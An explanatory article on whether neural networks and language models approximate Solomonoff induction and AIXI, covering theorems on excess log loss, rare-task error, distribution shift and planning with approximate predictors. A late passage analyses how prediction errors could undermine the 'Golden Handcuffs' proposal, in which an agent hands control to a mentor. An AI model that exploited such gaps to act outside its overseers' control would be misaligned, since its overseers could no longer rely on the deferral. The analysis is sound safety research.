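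The context trees provided the clearest test, because context tree weighting calculates the ideal forecasts for such data. The largest transformer came very close to those forecasts. Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for random programs, so the networks were compared with a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. Larger networks did better, and networks trained only on random programs could also predict some of the other sequences. But the transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training, a problem Li and Teng still list as open.

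The experiment supports the claim that a network can learn to imitate a Bayesian average. The evidence that it can imitate Solomonoff's is weaker, since most random programs are short and print simple patterns. Under coin-flip sampling, a particular 40-bit program appears about once in a trillion samples. Levin search needs a factor of $2^{\ell}$ in computing time to find a program of length $\ell$, and here the same factor applies to the number of training sequences. A network can do better only if what it learns from common programs carries over to rare ones, and the theorem about the mixture doesn't establish whether it will.

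Peter Bloem's *Universal Pre-training by Iterated Random Computation* (2025) reports that training a network first on the output of random computations can help it learn real data later. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), by Genewein, Grau-Moya and others, reviews the approach and identifies the case of imperfectly trained networks as an important gap in the theory, which Li and Teng's theorems address.

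### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

A language model trained on human-written text also minimises log loss over many sources, so its ideal target is also a mixture, but the mixture's weights depend on the available text rather than on program length. Young and Witbrock nevertheless hypothesised in 2024 that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of sequence prediction, and they discussed evidence for and against this.

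Wan and Mei (2025) made a stronger claim and supported it with a construction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the claim but explain the construction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A language model can compress a string through arithmetic coding, which turns the model's forecasts into a code whose length is about the model's total log loss. The code, the model and a decoder together form a program that prints the string. Each such program contributes a term to the sum for $M$, so the sum of their weights, $\overline{M}$, can't exceed $M$. Better training shortens the codes and raises $\overline{M}$.

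This part of the argument is correct, but the result is weak, because any working compressor also gives a lower bound on $M$. The bound can be far below $M$. A model that has not memorised the first 1,000 digits of π and predicts each at chance needs about 3,300 bits for the digits alone. If a 500-bit program calculates π, that program's weight is at least $2^{2800}$ times the model's. To interpret the model's next-word forecasts as Solomonoff's, Wan and Mei have to assume that $\overline{M}$ is already close to $M$, which is the point in dispute.

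Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff's method, but argue that training on log loss doesn't guarantee it. Log loss rewards a network for matching whatever distribution it is trained on, and the formula doesn't list programs or weight them by length. More computing power only brings the network closer to that distribution. In the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the preference for short programs came from the people who generated the data.

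Both sides can accept the formula for the excess loss. They disagree about how close the mixture behind human writing is to a universal one, which nobody has measured. Text contains traces of a huge number of processes, including arithmetic, chess games, and computer programs and their output. But if a computable source has no weight in that mixture, minimising log loss does not train the network to predict it well.

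Zenil and colleagues also ran a direct test, in which they gave 26 language models (0.8 to 35 billion parameters) streams of digits produced by a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared each model's log loss with that of a simple counting rule, like the one at the nodes of a context tree. A mixture that gives the rule a weight of 10% can lose at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits more than the rule in total. After 24 symbols, the best model had lost 4.5 bits more than the rule, the median model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more.

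The 3.32-bit threshold depends on the choice of a 10% weight, but Solomonoff's theory allows any positive weight. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off between 7 and 13 bits behind. A mixture that gave the rule a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,000 would do the same, so their results are compatible with a mixture. The other models kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against a mixture, though they might have levelled off in a longer stream. The models also gave some probability to symbols that the programs never print, so part of their loss may come from uncertainty about the format. The test doesn't cover models above 35 billion parameters.

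A second experiment by the same group provides less evidence about language models. They trained a small transformer on the first 16 bits of a sequence and had it predict the next 64. Over 48 sequences, it got 54% of the bits right. A predictor that searched a list of 11,250 possible rules and weighted the matching ones by program length got 65%. But the list contained the correct rule, whereas the transformer was trained from scratch on only 16 bits. Giving all the matching rules equal weight did even better, at 75%, so the advantage came mainly from having the list rather than from preferring short programs. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that their small transformer does not stand in for a leading language model.

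Nathan Young has since raised a different problem with the comparison, which also affects his paper with Witbrock. Solomonoff's predictor continues a single sequence and has no training stage. Joining all the training texts into one long sequence would make their order a pattern to predict. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, he proposes a predictor that spreads its weight over all universal machines and shifts it towards those that predicted the training data well. Its average excess error tends to zero as the dataset grows. He also proves that the class of such predictors is the same as Solomonoff's original class. His proposal better describes what an ideal language model would do, but it is not evidence that real ones come close.

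### Language-model agents as a counterexample

The claim that no practical approximation to AIXI works on real-world problems would be false if language models counted as approximations. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from AI systems in 2026. In one, AI translated Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, which OpenAI itself reported, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches. Agents built on context trees could not have attempted either task.

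These systems don't descend from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, write that universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI. Engineers scaled up language models because measured performance kept improving. The theory offered an explanation afterwards, which is weaker evidence for the theory than producing the design in advance would have been.

The similarity to AIXI still holds in one respect. Genewein and colleagues suggest that following AIXI would mean training a large predictor on varied data and then adding search and planning. They consider it an open question whether today's agents do this. Some agents search explicitly, while others may have learned to plan through reinforcement learning. The same models still have trouble learning continually, working with very long contexts and planning reliably.

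Zenil and colleagues would object to the counterexample for another reason. They describe leading AI systems such as Fable and Astra as neurosymbolic, meaning they combine a network with explicit programs and checks. On that view, the success of an agent that writes code, runs it and corrects the errors doesn't show that its network predicts as Solomonoff's theory prescribes. Someone could instead call the whole system, including the code and checks, an approximation to AIXI, but would then have to explain why it is closer to AIXI than any other capable program is.

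A more exact comparison would measure how much more log loss a predictor incurs than the universal mixture. No one can compute the mixture, so no one knows the difference for a language model, but we can still ask what a given difference would guarantee.

### A small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng assume that the excess loss, summed over the whole sequence and averaged over the mixture, is at most $\eta$ bits. They measure performance in a particular environment by the total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the true probabilities and the forecasts. When a bit is certain, a 50% forecast has an error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and a forecast that is certain of the wrong value has an error of 2, the maximum, so the total over $n$ predictions can't exceed $2n$.

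For the exact mixture, the total error in an environment of weight $w$ is at most $\ln 2 \cdot \log_2(1/w)$, which is the familiar bound proportional to the environment's complexity $K$. For the approximate predictor, Li and Teng prove that it is at most

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right),$$

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. Under a universal mixture $w$ is about $2^{-K}$, so the bound is of order $K + \eta \cdot 2^K$.

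Let $\eta = 0.01$ bits and $K = 20$. Then $\eta \cdot 2^K$ is about 10,500. The total error over 1,000 predictions can be at most 2,000, so the bound is uninformative. The table shows how quickly the bound reaches this point.

| Complexity $K$ | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound with $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 22 |
| 15 bits | 10 | about 380 |
| 20 bits | 14 | about 11,500 |

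A 20-bit program is shorter than three bytes, so almost any environment of practical interest is far beyond the last row. An excess of 0.01 bits over 1,000 predictions is only 0.00001 bits per prediction, which is a very demanding standard.

Li and Teng show that no proof could improve this bound by more than a constant factor. Take an environment that prints one fixed sequence, and suppose the mixture gives the first 30 bits of that sequence a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Now build a predictor that matches the mixture except when a sequence starts with those 30 bits, in which case it gives 50% forecasts for the remaining 970 bits. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and only in about one in a million training sequences, so together they add at most 0.001 bits to the average loss, a tenth of the permitted $\eta$. But in the environment that prints this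 sequence, the 50% forecasts produce a total error of about 485. In a longer sequence, the full 0.01 bits would allow more than 10,000 such forecasts.

The construction needs an opening that is about as improbable under the mixture as the environment itself. Li and Teng use a counting argument to find infinitely many environments with such openings in the universal mixture. They don't claim that training produces predictors like this one, which puts all its error in one place by design. But training on average log loss does little to prevent them, because correcting all 970 forecasts would improve the loss by at most 0.001 bits.

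If we draw environments according to their weights in the mixture, however, the expected extra squared error is at most $\ln 2 \cdot \eta$, or 0.007 for $\eta = 0.01$. The predictor above easily satisfies this bound, because its error of 485 has a weight of only one millionth in the average. A network can therefore score very well on average and still fail completely on a rare task. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks despite such weak guarantees for individual tasks. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on a trained model.

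### Families of tasks and the choice of machine

An intermediate theorem covers a change in how often each environment occurs. If no environment becomes more than $C$ times as likely as in training, the average extra error, compared with the ideal mixture for the new frequencies, is at most

$$\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a family of related tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data, and we test only on that family. Then $C = 1{,}000$, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the bound is about 28. Individual tasks in the family may be far rarer, but the average over the family depends only on its total share. If we add examples until the family makes up a tenth of the data, $C$ falls to 10 and the bound to about 3, provided training still reaches the same $\eta$. Li and Teng use this to justify targeted training data and mixing old data into later training so that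 a model does not forget earlier tasks.

The theorem also shows that an approximate predictor is less protected than Solomonoff's exact predictor against a bad choice of universal machine. If two machines can simulate each other with $c$ extra bits, switching between them adds only about $c$ bits to the exact predictor's loss, but the bound for the approximate predictor contains a term of order $4^c \eta$. With $c = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this term is again about 10,500. The choice of machine may therefore matter a great deal for a trained network.

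Two proposed changes to training, supported by proofs but no experiments, could protect rare tasks. If the training data is labelled by category, one can minimise the largest excess loss of any category instead of the average. One can also train on a higher power of the log loss, which penalises very bad forecasts more severely. With the square, the term $\eta/w$ becomes $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, where $\eta$ now measures the excess of the squared loss. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $w = 2^{-20}$ this is about 100 instead of 10,500, though the new bound also has a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

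A real network learns from a finite sample, so it may give probability zero to something it never saw, and its log loss is infinite if that thing then happens. Squared error can't become infinite, and Li and Teng show that the error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate depends on the probability of the least likely sequence that can occur. If every string of 1,000 bits is possible, the published argument requires roughly $2^{2000}$ training sequences, so it proves that the error eventually disappears but gives no useful bound for the datasets we have. Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to help develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them.

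Suwandi adds that the starting assumption fails for long sequences. The total excess loss of any fixed computable predictor against a mixture that contains every computable sequence grows at least in proportion to the length, because some program prints a diagonal sequence on which the predictor keeps losing at least about 0.68 bits per symbol. The growth may be extremely slow, since the mixture may give that program very little weight, but it still means that one can assume a fixed $\eta$ only for sequences up to a chosen length.

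### Planning with an approximate predictor

The predictions an agent needs depend on its actions. Suwandi studies an agent that uses a predictor trained on episodes in which a different policy chose the actions. Each history and next action has one probability of occurring under the agent's policy and another under the training policy, both computed under the mixture. The coverage factor $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second. If the agent always begins with an action that the training policy took first in 1% of episodes, $\kappa$ is at least 100, and it is infinite if the training policy never began with that action.

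The agent's total squared error is then of order at most

$$K + \kappa\,\eta \cdot 2^K.$$

With $\kappa = 100$, the term of 10,500 becomes about a million. Suwandi proves that infinitely many environments in the universal mixture allow an error of this order if the episodes are long enough. A rare environment and a rare action can therefore compound the error.

The exact factor at any one prediction is the coverage ratio at that prediction multiplied by how much the history so far has raised the environment's weight. Suppose the environment started with a weight of one in a million and the coverage ratio is 100. If nothing in the history distinguishes the environment from the others, its weight hasn't changed and the factor is 100. If the evidence has raised its weight to one in a thousand, the factor is 100 times 1,000. It reaches 100 times a million only if the history identifies the environment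 with certainty.

So if all environments look alike before every prediction that counts, the factor doesn't depend on how rare the environment is. The full product also doesn't arise if the agent's unusual actions and the evidence identifying the environment occur in separate histories. Having the unusual action come first isn't enough to avoid the full product. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent takes a rare action in round one and an observation reveals the environment in round two. Both worsen the prediction in round three because both are in its history.

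The bound on planning concerns the value of a policy, its expected total reward in an episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Choose a limit $c$, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the policy ever reaches a point where its coverage ratio exceeds $c$. The predictor's estimate of the policy's value then differs from the mixture's by at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\,\eta}.$$

For $c = 10$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.24. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate can misestimate both that policy and the best one, so it may lose up to 0.47 if the same figures hold for both. Dividing $\eta$ by 100 divides the square root by only 10 and leaves $\delta$ unchanged. Suwandi gives examples to show that neither term can be avoided.

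In one example, an agent chooses 20 actions in a row, each either 0 or 1. Every sequence has a 1/2 chance of a reward, except twenty 0s, which has a 1/4 chance. The predictor gives the correct chance for every other sequence but predicts 3/4 for twenty 0s. Random training actions produce that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake raises the average log loss by less than a millionth of a bit. The planner maximizes predicted reward, so it chooses twenty 0s. Model errors also affect sampled planning with context trees, but here the search selects the sequence with the largest error.

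The bound on value contains no factor of $2^K$ because it compares averages over the whole mixture. It therefore guarantees little about the environment the agent is actually in. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse. A tiny error in the predictor can change which action the agent chooses. The average value stays the same, but in one of the environments the agent's reward falls from 1 to 0.

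This matters for proposals that derive safety from an ideal Bayesian agent. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects a low enough reward. An approximate version makes the same decision if the ideal value is further from the threshold than the possible error. To make the agent cautious, its designers let it believe that very large losses are possible, which enlarges the error in proportion to the reward range. If rewards range from −9 to 1, a value error of 0.05 on the scaled rewards becomes 0.5. Even if both versions always call the mentor at the same times, they may otherwise act differently, as in the two-environment example.

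Suwandi's theorems apply to any predictor if $\eta$ and the coverage ratios are known, but nobody knows them for a network trained on text. The proofs also assume forecasts that sum to 1 and episodes of fixed length, so they don't carry over directly to AIXI, whose predictor reserves some probability for programs that stop printing. Suwandi suggests starting with small artificial worlds that have a finite list of environments, where one can calculate the ideal policy values exactly and measure how close a trained network comes to the worst case.
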